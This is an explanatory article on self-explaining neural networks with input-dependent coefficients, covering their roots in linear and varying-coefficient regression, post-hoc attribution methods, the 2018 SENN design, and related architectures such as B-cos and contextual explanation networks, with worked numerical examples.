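# Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Input-Dependent Coefficients

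## Background: linear models and explanations built into a network

A self-explaining neural network makes each prediction as a weighted sum of a small number of features, using coefficients that a neural network computes for that input. The features and coefficients also serve as the explanation, because they make up the sum that produced the output. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) starts from linear regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, and generalizes it step by step to reach this design.

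### Linear regression and why people can read it

Linear regression predicts a number with a weighted sum of features $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n$$

A statistician estimates the coefficients $\theta_i$ once from data and applies the same ones to every case. *Explain Individual Predictions*, a section of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, applies a model of daily bicycle rentals to one Thursday in January 2011. The temperature was 1.6 °C and its term was 177.6 rentals, which implies a coefficient of about 111 rentals per degree. The working-day term added another 124.9 rentals.

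Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons for calling a linear model interpretable. Its features are observed quantities, such as a thermometer reading, so their meaning is clear. The sign and size of each coefficient show whether a feature pushes the prediction up or down and by how much. The terms are added together, so a reader can interpret the temperature term without knowing the humidity.

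Linear models are easy to interpret only when they use few features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will understand why the model made it, even if every weight is shown. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, cite the researcher Zachary Lipton's view that a linear model with very many inputs is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network. This objection does not apply to sparse linear models, in which most coefficients are zero.

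### Networks, losses and slopes

Linear regression uses the same coefficients for every input. The bicycle model predicts 111 more rentals for each extra degree of warmth, both in January and in a July heatwave, when extra warmth probably keeps riders at home. A neural network doesn't have this restriction. It passes the input through a series of layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Stacked layers can approximate very complicated relationships, but a weight in the middle of the network doesn't correspond to anything a person could name, because its effect on the output depends on everything that comes after it.

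To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on a set of examples (the average squared error, say). An optimisation algorithm then changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss. If the engineers want something besides accuracy, they add a penalty term, so that the algorithm minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

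The penalty is large when the network lacks the desired property, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives the property relative to accuracy. Even with the penalty, the trained network can satisfy the property only roughly on the training examples, and there is no guarantee that it will do so on inputs unlike them.

Two more terms come from calculus. The gradient of an output is the list of its slopes, one for each input: how fast the output changes per unit of that input while the others stay put. For linear regression the gradient is just the list of coefficients, the same everywhere. For a neural network it differs from one input to the next. When a function has several outputs, each output has its own list of slopes, and the table that stacks these lists is the Jacobian. Take two intermediate features, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 x_2$, at the point $x_1 = 2$,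 $x_2 = 5$:

| | slope in $x_1$ | slope in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 5 | 2 |

If the final output is $3h_1 + 2h_2$, the Jacobian converts its slopes in the features (3 and 2) into slopes in the raw inputs: $3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 5 = 13$ for $x_1$ and $3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 = 7$ for $x_2$. Self-explaining networks need this conversion because their coefficients apply to intermediate features rather than to the raw inputs.

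### Explaining afterwards or by construction

Post-hoc methods leave an unreadable network unchanged and compute an explanation after training. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied gradient maps to image classifiers. Close to one image, a class score is approximately linear in the pixels, with its slopes as weights, and a gradient map shows the size of the slope at each pixel. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of one input (by deleting words from a text, for example), runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its Shapley value, a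 quantity from game theory that averages the feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

In each case the user gets a list of weights or credits, much as if the model were linear near that input. Such lists can be very useful. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME also needs no access to the model's internals, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that an after-the-fact explanation may be the only option for a model that has already been trained.

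The methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), who cite this comparison in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference point from which a method measures a feature's effect. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

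Even in the bicycle model, a feature's contribution depends on the baseline. The temperature term of 177.6 rentals compares the cold Thursday with a day at 0 °C. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's distance from its average. If the average temperature is 15 °C, SHAP gives temperature a contribution of about −1,480 rentals for the same day. The two figures have opposite signs, but each is correct for its baseline.

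The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," and built-in explanations are meant to keep that advantage in more complex models. The network computes the explanation as a step toward its prediction, so there is no second model that could misrepresent the first. The terms for this contrast vary. Marcinkevičs and Vogt follow Cynthia Rudin in calling models with built-in explanations interpretable and post-hoc methods explainable, whereas Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the two words interchangeably in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*.

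An explanation built into the network still depends on a reference point. A self-explaining network multiplies each coefficient by its feature, as in the bicycle example, so it measures contributions from zero. Zero is a natural reference for a count of previous convictions, but much less so for a learned feature, whose zero may be an accident of training. Ji and colleagues also warn that having a separate structure for contributions does not make them meaningful. Without constraints, the contributions may reflect spurious correlations or tangled interactions among features, in which case they add up exactly to the network's output but tell the reader little.

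What, then, should an explanation achieve? Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three aims, for post-hoc and built-in explanations alike:

- Explicitness: people can understand the explanation immediately.
- Faithfulness: the scores reflect what the model's output actually depends on.
- Stability: similar inputs receive similar explanations.

The faithfulness and stability of an explanation can conflict. An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but useless. If a model's behaviour changes abruptly between two nearby inputs, a faithful explanation must change abruptly too, and a post-hoc method can smooth out that change only by losing some faithfulness. A designer who controls training can instead make the model itself behave more smoothly.

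### Coefficients that vary, from statistics to neural networks

Statisticians had made linear regression more flexible in a similar way decades earlier. Suppose a drug helps younger patients and harms older ones. A regression with a single coefficient for the drug combines the two groups and may show no effect. Letting the coefficient depend on age solves this problem.

Siegfried, Tamási and Hothorn (2026), in *Smooth transformation models for survival analysis*, model the effect of the drug oxaliplatin as a smooth function of age. Their data come from a trial of 1,236 patients with rectal cancer, of whom 613 received the drug on top of the standard treatment. Hofheinz and colleagues had looked for an effect that changes with age in the same trial. Doctors often know only that a cancer came back between two check-ups, and the newer analysis also accounts for this uncertainty.

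Models of this type are varying-coefficient models. Fan and Zhang (1999), in *Statistical Estimation in Varying Coefficient Models*, write that the idea was scattered around textbooks and that nobody fully explored its potential until the work of Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu in 1991 and of Hastie and Tibshirani in 1993. In their notation the outcome is

$$Y = a_1(U) X_1 + \dots + a_p(U) X_p + \varepsilon$$

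where the $X_j$ are the features, $U$ is the variable that changes their effects (age, in the drug example) and $\varepsilon$ is random error. To estimate the coefficients at age 60, one can fit a regression in which patients close to 60 count most, then repeat the exercise at other ages. LIME later used much the same device, a locally weighted linear fit, on the outputs of a model instead of on patients. Fan and Zhang applied their version to daily records from Hong Kong for 1994 and 1995, to see how the association between air pollutants and hospital admissions for circulatory and respiratory problems shifted over time.

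Later work let coefficients depend on more variables and in more flexible ways. Tibshirani and Friedman (2017), in *A Pliable Lasso*, let variables such as gender, age or time adjust each coefficient, while keeping the adjustments sparse. *VCBART* (2020) describes a model of cognitive test scores, with 27,844 observations of 4,167 people. In this model, the effects of childhood circumstances and later health can vary with age, race, marital status and other social factors, with minimal assumptions about the shape of that variation.

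These models stay readable because the outcome is a linear function of the features once the modifiers are fixed, as Rios Avila explains in an account of fitting them with the statistics package Stata. For example, if a doctor sets the age at 60, the drug's coefficient is the difference, on the model's scale, between patients with and without the drug.

According to Marcinkevičs and Vogt, the key difference between self-explaining networks and the statistical models is that the features themselves act as the modifiers. Contextual explanation networks, a slightly earlier neural design, keep a separate set of context variables for that role. In a self-explaining network, changing a feature may change its own coefficient and all the others, even if every other variable is held fixed. A coefficient therefore can't automatically be read as the effect of one more unit of its feature. Training has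 to make that reading valid, at least approximately and near each input.

Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks into five families, according to whether the explanation consists of feature attributions, explicit mathematical functions, concepts, comparisons with typical cases or logical rules. They put the 2018 design in the attribution family and call it a pioneering study of input-dependent coefficients. The most similar designs in that family include neural additive models, which give every feature its own small network and add up the results. In the basic additive model, a feature's contribution depends on that feature alone, so one curve can show it for every input. A self-explaining network has no such curve because it lets the weight of one feature depend on all the others, as the effect of a drug depends on age.

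Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a model that keeps the weighted sum used in linear regression but has a neural network compute the coefficients for each input. A small number of concepts, either given in advance or learned, replace the raw features. During training, a penalty pushes the coefficients to match the slopes of the output with respect to those concepts, so that the model behaves approximately like a linear regression around any one input.

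## How the network computes and explains a prediction

### From linear regression to the general form

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turn linear regression into their model in three steps. The first replaces the fixed coefficients with a function $\theta(x)$ that returns a new list of coefficients for every input:

$$f(x) = \theta_1(x)\,x_1 + \dots + \theta_n(x)\,x_n$$

They leave out the constant term for simplicity. If a deep network computes $\theta(x)$ without constraints, the model is nearly as powerful as any other deep network and, as they admit, no more interpretable. The formula still looks linear, but the coefficients can change abruptly between similar inputs. Someone who learns that each extra degree adds 111 bicycle rentals then can't rely on that number even for a day half a degree warmer. The first step therefore also requires that similar inputs get similar coefficients.

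The second step changes what the coefficients multiply. A single pixel means very little to a person, who recognises a digit by its strokes. Doctors looking for tumours in a scan pay attention to the ruggedness or elongation of the tissue. The model therefore computes a small number $k$ of concepts from the input and weights those:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

This is the formula of a self-explaining neural network, or SENN. Each $h_i(x)$ is a number that measures how strongly concept $i$ is present. The concepts can be sums over groups of inputs, expert-designed filters, distances to chosen examples, or features learned by a network. Setting $h(x) = x$ gives the first formula again, with the raw inputs as concepts.

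Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call models of this kind pseudo-linear and classify them as varying-coefficient models, a family from statistics. They describe the multiplication as a "second look" at the data, because the model uses the input once to compute the coefficients and again when it applies them to the features.

The third step replaces the sum with a more general function $g$ that combines the contributions $\theta_i(x) h_i(x)$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want $g$ to not depend on the order of the contributions, to keep each concept's effect separate by not multiplying contributions together, and to preserve the sign and relative size of each. This step matters mostly for the theory. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks: A Review*, a blog post from a student project that rebuilt the model, notes that all the experiments in the 2018 paper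 use the plain sum.

### One input, from pixels to a probability

The network implements the formula in three parts. The concept encoder takes the input and outputs $h(x)$. The coefficient network takes the same input and outputs $\theta(x)$. The aggregator multiplies each concept by its coefficient and adds up the products. Because the coefficient network works directly from the input, it can respond to details that no concept captures. A conference reviewer of the paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the design to the "two-tower" models in recommendation systems, with one tower for features and the other for coefficients.

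A classifier needs a score for each class. All classes share the same concepts, but each has its own coefficients, so with $k$ concepts and $m$ classes the coefficient network outputs $k \times m$ numbers. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) write these numbers as a matrix with one row per class. Multiplying this matrix by the list of concepts gives the list of scores.

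Suppose a model classifies a handwritten digit as a 7 or a 2 using three concepts: a long diagonal stroke, a loop at the bottom left and a horizontal bar at the top. (The numbers and names are invented, and a real encoder would not supply names.) For one image, the encoder returns $h = (0.8, 0.1, 0.5)$. The coefficient network returns $(2.0, -1.0, 0.4)$ for "7" and $(0.5, 3.0, 0.2)$ for "2".

| Concept | Value | Coefficient for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Coefficient for "2" | Contribution to "2" |
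|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diagonal stroke | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2. Loop | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 3. Top bar | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score | | | **1.7** | | **0.8** |

The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P(\text{"7"}) = \frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7} + e^{0.8}} \approx 0.71$$

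The model predicts "7" with a probability of 71%. The contributions add up to the scores, not the probabilities. The diagonal stroke therefore adds 1.6 to the score of "7", but its effect on the probability depends on how close the two scores already are.

To check how much the answer depends on the stroke, a reader can set both coefficients of concept 1 to zero. This leaves scores of 0.1 for "7" and 0.4 for "2", so the answer changes to "2", with a probability of 57%. Removing the loop instead would raise the probability of "7" to 79%. In an ordinary image classifier, removing a feature means painting over some pixels with black or an average colour, and the choice of colour can affect the result. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola present being able to remove a concept without choosing a replacement as an advantage of the additive form.

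However, removing the diagonal stroke's contribution leaves the other terms unchanged only within the sum. The coefficient network computed the top bar's coefficients, 0.4 and 0.2, from an image that included the stroke. It might have returned different coefficients for an image without it.

### Why the coefficient alone can mislead

The largest coefficient in the table is 3.0, for the loop under "2". But the image contains hardly any loop, so this concept contributed only 0.3. The diagonal stroke contributed more, 0.4, although its coefficient is only 0.5. A user who ranked concepts by coefficient would therefore wrongly name the loop as the main evidence for "2".

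The same trap exists in ordinary regression. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a formula for the horsepower of a car:

$$2.466 \times \text{top speed} - 13.13 \times \text{length} + 0.063 \times \text{engine displacement} - 206.9$$

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but only because it is measured in metres. An extra half metre lowers the prediction by about 7 horsepower, while an extra 500 cubic centimetres of displacement raises it by about 32, despite displacement's tiny coefficient. Learned concepts make the problem worse because they have no natural units. If the encoder doubled every value of the loop concept and the coefficient network halved its coefficients, every prediction would stay the same, but the loop would look half as important to a user who read only the coefficients.

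The sign of a coefficient can also mislead, because an encoder may output negative values, and a positive coefficient then produces a negative contribution. For this reason, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks: A Review* warns that it makes no sense to look at the coefficients alone.

A coefficient measures how much the score would change if its concept increased slightly. If the loop rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the score of "2" would rise by 0.3. The same increase in the diagonal stroke would raise it by only 0.05. These figures are right only if the coefficients stay about the same when the concepts change, so the network has to be trained to keep them stable.

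To explain a single prediction, Rousseeuw measures each term from the average value of its variable, as SHAP does for a linear model with independent features. A loan applicant can then see that a high interest rate counted against the application while everything else was better than average. In a linear model, this shifts the baseline by the same constant for every prediction, but in a self-explaining network the baseline would differ for every input because the average concept value is multiplied by a coefficient that changes with the input.

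For classification, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola are mainly interested in the coefficients of the predicted class, and Lobet and Chiaromonte suggest that one could discard the others. This keeps the explanation short, but the model chooses a class by comparing scores, so a concept that added 5 to the score of every digit would dominate the explanation of any prediction without influencing the choice.

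Nowosadko and colleagues, who work at Ericsson, use a measure that avoids this problem. Their model decides when a phone should connect to or disconnect from a base station, and takes 13 readings, such as signal strength and the load on each station, directly as its concepts. They report both the coefficients and the contributions, which they call effect scores. To describe how the model behaves over many decisions they calculate a "sway score", the contribution of a concept to the chosen action minus its largest contribution to any other action. In the digit example the sways are:

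- diagonal stroke: $1.6 - 0.4 = 1.2$
- loop: $-0.1 - 0.3 = -0.4$
- top bar: $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$

They add up to 0.9, which is the lead of "7" over "2". Removing the stroke flips the answer because its sway is larger than that lead. With three or more classes, the sum need not equal the lead, because the strongest rival class may differ between concepts.

### The definition and its five conditions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a model self-explaining if it has the form

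$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \dots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big)$$

and meets five conditions. Below, $z_i$ stands for the contribution $\theta_i(x) h_i(x)$.

| Condition | In symbols | In words | How a designer meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | $g$ is monotone and $g(z_1, \dots, z_k) = g_1(z_1) + \dots + g_k(z_k)$ | Each contribution has its own separate effect on the output | By construction |
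| P2 | $\partial g / \partial z_i \ge 0$ | A larger contribution never lowers the output | By construction |
| P3 | $\lVert\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$ for all $x$ close to $x_0$ | Near any input, the coefficients change at most $L$ times as much as the concepts | By training, approximately |
| P4 | None | People can interpret the concepts | By judgement |
| P5 | $k$ is small | There are few concepts | By judgement |

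If a neural network computes $\theta(x)$, the model is a self-explaining neural network. The explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs $(h_i(x), \theta_i(x))$. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) classes this as a function-based explanation, meaning that the user can calculate an output from it, which a list of importance scores alone doesn't allow.

The plain sum satisfies P1 and P2. So does a weighted sum $\sum_i A_i z_i$ with positive weights, which the 2018 paper mentions as another option. But unequal weights break two of the informal requirements for $g$. The order of the contributions then affects the output, and their relative sizes no longer match their relative effects on it. A user would have to multiply each contribution by its $A_i$ before comparing them.

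P3 is the most technical condition, and the choice of $g$ does not help satisfy it. It has to hold only near each input, and $L$ can differ between inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered a single bound for all inputs but thought it might be too restrictive for real data. If two neighbouring images have identical concept values, the right-hand side is zero, so their coefficients must also be identical. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because the coefficient network takes the raw image as input. When the concepts are the raw inputs, P3 is easy to satisfy. Standard networks have no infinitely steep slopes, so some $L$ always exists, but the definition sets no upper limit on it, and users need it to be small.

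P4 and P5 depend on the application, as the paper says. For P5, a designer fixes the number of concepts before training, but no formula determines whether five or fifty is few enough. The definition includes no test for P4.

### The networks of 2018 and their training

The 2018 experiments used three sizes of model. The smallest was for tabular data, which came from several benchmark datasets in a University of California, Irvine repository and from the COMPAS dataset. COMPAS pairs demographic facts about people with a private company's scores for their risk of reoffending. The table columns served directly as concepts, and the coefficient network had a few layers of at most ten units each.

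For MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the encoder had to learn its concepts. It used two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer with one output per concept. The coefficient network had the same structure but ten times as many outputs (50 for five concepts), because each of the ten digits needs its own coefficients.

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For this dataset, the encoder stayed as small as before, but the coefficient network grew to five convolutional layers, with up to 512 filters each, and three further layers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put most of the model's capacity into the coefficients so that the model would remain powerful even when the concepts are just the raw inputs.

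Lobet and Chiaromonte call the added value of a self-explaining network with learned concepts "questionable". An ordinary classifier already ends in a weighted sum of learned features, with fixed weights, so its only black box is the part that produces the features. A self-explaining network with learned concepts adds a second black box that produces the weights. This objection is serious for the image models, where users have to take both parts on trust, but much weaker for the COMPAS model, whose concepts are columns that anyone can look up. Lobet and Chiaromonte make a similar distinction, since in their own design people choose the features and only the coefficients come from a network.

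Both networks learn together, by minimising a loss with three terms:

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{gradient penalty} + \xi \times \text{concept loss}$$

The prediction loss compares the output with the correct label. The gradient penalty encourages the network to meet condition P3. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, which describes another re-implementation, explains that this penalty is high when the slope of the whole model differs greatly from the slope it would have with the coefficients frozen. The concept loss includes the reconstruction loss, which compares the input with a copy rebuilt from the concepts, and, in practice, a sparsity penalty.

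The last two terms have separate weights, $\lambda$ and $\xi$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the second term's constraint on the coefficients. The third term drops out when the concepts are raw inputs, as in the tabular models and the Ericsson model, because there is no encoder to train.

### Reading an explanation of a handwritten digit

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show explanations for two MNIST digits from a model that classifies 99.03% of the test images correctly. The example on their poster has five concepts, C1 to C5, each with a bar on a scale from −100 to 100. A grid next to the bars shows each concept's top-activating examples, the training images on which it takes its highest values.

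A user would probably start with the longest bars. Concept C3 counts strongly in favour of the prediction for both digits. The label "C3" doesn't describe the concept, so the user has to find its images in the grid and work out what they have in common. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola see diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s, and find such a stroke in both inputs. The images for C4 are mostly stylised 2s. C4 matters for the second digit and counts against the prediction for the first.

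The same figure shows heat maps from several post-hoc methods, which colour the pixels that mattered. These give finer detail about where the evidence is. The self-explaining network gives only five numbers, which is easier to take in, but the user has to supply the meaning of each one. (With raw pixels as concepts, it would produce a heat map as well.)

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks: A Review* interprets the figure a little differently. It identifies the first digit as a 9 and describes C3 as a horizontal dash and a diagonal stroke, adding that such explanations "require some imagination". The two descriptions of C3 overlap, but they would lead to different expectations about a plain slanted 1, for example, which has the stroke but no dash. The bars are numerically exact, but they don't show which description is right.

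An example from CIFAR-10 shows how an explanation might help a user understand a mistake. The model's concepts mostly correspond to dominant colours and simple patterns, such as stripes. It misclassified a photograph of a deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had lowered the score for "deer". To see this, the user needs the contributions to "deer", which was not the predicted class.

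## The coefficient network: what it is free to do and how designs restrict it

### One prediction, many explanations

The formula of a self-explaining network puts almost no restriction on the coefficients. Take any function $F$, however complicated, and any concepts that are not all zero at once, and set

$$\theta(x) = \frac{F(x)\,h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert h(x)\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared concept values. Multiplying each coefficient by its concept and adding up gives $F(x)\,\lVert h(x)\rVert^2 / \lVert h(x)\rVert^2$, which is $F(x)$ exactly. The trick works for any black box, and it works just as well if the concepts are meaningless. A model can therefore have the form of a weighted sum without being any easier to understand.

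Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, show the problem on a function that anyone can check by hand, $y = x_1 + 3x_2$. The right coefficients are obviously 1 and 3. At the point $(2, 4)$ the output is 14, but a network could also reach 14 with the coefficients 7 and 0. The general formula above gives a third pair, 1.4 and 2.8, and a fourth pair will matter in a moment:

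| Coefficients | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Output | Non-zero coefficients | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| (7, 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| (1.4, 2.8) | 2.8 | 11.2 | 14 | 2 | 4.2 |
| (0, 3.5) | 0 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 3.5 |

The prediction gives one equation, $2\theta_1 + 4\theta_2 = 14$, for two unknowns. With twenty concepts there would be twenty unknowns and still one equation. More data doesn't help, because false coefficients can fit every data point. A network that returns $\theta_1(x) = (x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1$ and $\theta_2(x) = 0$ predicts perfectly wherever $x_1$ is not zero, but the explanation it gives every user is that $x_2$ is irrelevant.

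A preference for simple explanations can make this problem worse. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients favours (7, 0), which has one, over (1, 3), which has two. This count changes in jumps and is awkward to train with, so engineers usually penalise the sum of the absolute values (the L1 penalty). Hammer and colleagues write that the L1 penalty also pushes the network towards solutions like (7, 0). That isn't quite right at this point, where the sum is 7 for (7, 0) and 4 for (1, 3). The L1 penalty would instead favour (0, 3.5), which is just as false.

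In general, assigning the whole output to the feature with the largest value at a given input minimizes an L1 penalty. At $(4, 2)$, where the output is 10, the coefficients with the lowest penalty are (2.5, 0). All the credit has moved from $x_2$ to $x_1$, although the function is the same.

### The reviewer's objection

In 2018, a reviewer of the paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the same worry, arguing that the design "just moves the uninterpretability" from the prediction to the coefficients because $\theta(x)$ is itself a neural network. The reviewer recommended against accepting the paper.

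Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola address this worry by requiring the coefficients to stay nearly constant around each input. In the example, if $x_2$ rises from 4 to 5, the true output becomes 17. A reader who holds the coefficients fixed at (1, 3) predicts 17, while one who holds them at (7, 0) predicts 14. With the second pair, the network outputs 17 only because its first coefficient jumps from 7 to 8.5. The pair (1.4, 2.8) is harder to rule out because it predicts 16.8, which is close to the true output. But if the coefficients had to be exactly constant over even a tiny neighbourhood, (1, 3) would be the only pair left. Most functions are curved, so a real network can meet the requirement only approximately, with the help of the gradient penalty.

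The reviewer knew about this requirement but still objected that it makes the model readable only in a very small region around the current input, while people want to compare that input with the rest of the data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola openly accept this restriction because a model that was linear everywhere would lose the power of a deep network.

Stable coefficients exclude explanations like (7, 0), and they show a patient how the prediction would respond to a small change. But they don't show why this patient got these coefficients and the next patient got others. In the statistical model of the cancer drug, a doctor could read that off a curve.

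### Ordinary networks that already have the form

Some standard networks can be written as a weighted sum with input-dependent coefficients, though they weren't designed for this. One example is a network that has no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums) and whose only nonlinear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For a given input, each unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the input has determined which units pass their sums on, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which combine into a single weighted sum, $W(x)\,x$.

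For example, let two hidden units compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and let the output be twice the first plus five times the second. At $(2, 4)$ the second unit is negative and is set to zero, so the output is $2x_1 + 2x_2 = 12$, with coefficients $(2, 2)$. At $(4, 2)$ both units are positive, so the output is $7x_1 - 3x_2 = 22$, with coefficients $(7, -3)$.

These coefficients equal the slopes of the output and stay constant as long as no unit switches between passing and blocking. A bias-free ReLU network with raw inputs as its concepts therefore behaves linearly around almost every input, as the 2018 design requires, without needing a penalty. But being linear very close to each input is not enough to make a model understandable. *B-cosification* (2024) notes that the matrix $W(x)$ is typically not easy to interpret. In a large network, a slight change to an image can also switch many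 units and replace the coefficients with quite different ones.

*B-cos Networks* (2022) keeps the form $W(x)\,x$ but changes the units so that the coefficients have to resemble patterns in the input. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$. A B-cos unit, as *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) writes it, computes

$$\widehat{w}^{\top} x \times |\cos(x, \widehat{w})|^{B-1}$$

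where $\widehat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length one and the cosine measures how closely it points in the same direction as the input. With $B = 1$ the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear. With $B = 2$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights has a cosine of 0.5, so the unit's output is halved, while a perfectly aligned input loses nothing. A unit can reach its maximum output only if its weights point the same way as its input. To give an image a high score for "dog", training therefore has to turn the weights towards patterns that appear in pictures of dogs.

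Stacked B-cos units still collapse into a single matrix for each input, and a map of its entries shows what the network responded to. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the idea to graph neural networks, points out that the weights of a ReLU network can be written in the same way but generally lack this meaning. *B-cosification* fine-tunes existing networks into B-cos ones instead of training them from scratch, and reports accuracy similar to that of conventional networks.

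The coefficients of a B-cos network are generally not slopes, because the cosine also changes when the input does. They show which patterns the network matched, not the effect of one more unit of brightness. Lobet and Chiaromonte have another reservation, because they think the coefficients should be multiplied by the features in the last step before the prediction. In a B-cos network, that multiplication happens in the first layer, and the single matrix appears only after all the later layers have been collapsed.

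### Coefficients that depend on other variables

The false solution $\theta_1(x) = (x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1$ is possible because the coefficient of $x_1$ may depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, remove that possibility. They divide the input into a context $c$, such as a photograph or a text, and a list of readable attributes $x$. A network computes the coefficients from the context alone, and the coefficients multiply only the attributes:

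$$f(x, c) = \theta_1(c)\,x_1 + \dots + \theta_p(c)\,x_p$$

Within one context the model is an ordinary linear regression, so its outputs determine its coefficients. Suppose that in some context it returns 14 at $(2, 4)$ and 1 at $(1, 0)$. The second output gives $\theta_1 = 1$, and the first then gives $\theta_2 = 3$. The pair $(7, 0)$ also gives 14 at $(2, 4)$, but it would return 7 at $(1, 0)$. With $p$ attributes, $p$ linearly independent cases are enough to determine the coefficients. Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove that LIME's linear fit recovers these coefficients in two-class problems if its samples lie close enough to the input and the coefficients change smoothly with the context.

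Even when the outputs determine the coefficients, the attributes may have no influence on the prediction. If the answer can be predicted from the context alone, the network can learn one set of coefficients for "yes" cases and another for "no" cases, and the choice between them then decides the prediction. Al-Shedivat and colleagues warn that this can happen when the attributes are derived from the context. This condition always holds for a self-explaining network with learned concepts, because it computes both its concepts and its coefficients from the same input.

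Their remedy is a training term that rewards the model when the choice of coefficients reveals little about the answer. They tested it on artificial data in which the context perfectly separates two classes, using a network that can choose between two linear models. The network used one linear model for each class when trained without the term, but when trained with it, each linear model separated the two classes within the contexts where the network used it.

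The design also has a second restriction. The network doesn't write coefficients from scratch but mixes them from a shared dictionary of $K$ sparse coefficient lists:

$$\theta(c) = \alpha_1(c)\,\theta_1 + \dots + \alpha_K(c)\,\theta_K$$

Here each $\theta_k$ is a full list of coefficients, and the proportions $\alpha_k(c)$ are never negative and add up to one. A dictionary with one entry gives plain linear regression, and a large one makes the model about as flexible as a deep network. If the dictionary is small, a person can read all of it before the model makes any predictions. This partly provides the overview of the whole data that the 2018 reviewer found lacking.

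In one experiment, Al-Shedivat and colleagues classified clusters of households in Uganda as poor or not poor. The context was satellite images, and the attributes were 65 variables from a survey of living standards. They trained the network on 500 clusters and tested it on 142. The dictionary held 16 linear models, but the network nearly always used one of two. It tended to use the first for urban areas and the second for rural ones. The two models gave quite different weights to the reliability of the water source and to the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick.

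| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Satellite images | 62.5% |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7% |
| Ordinary neural network | Both | 77.4% |
| Mixture of experts | Both | 77.9% |
| Contextual explanation network | Both | 81.5% |

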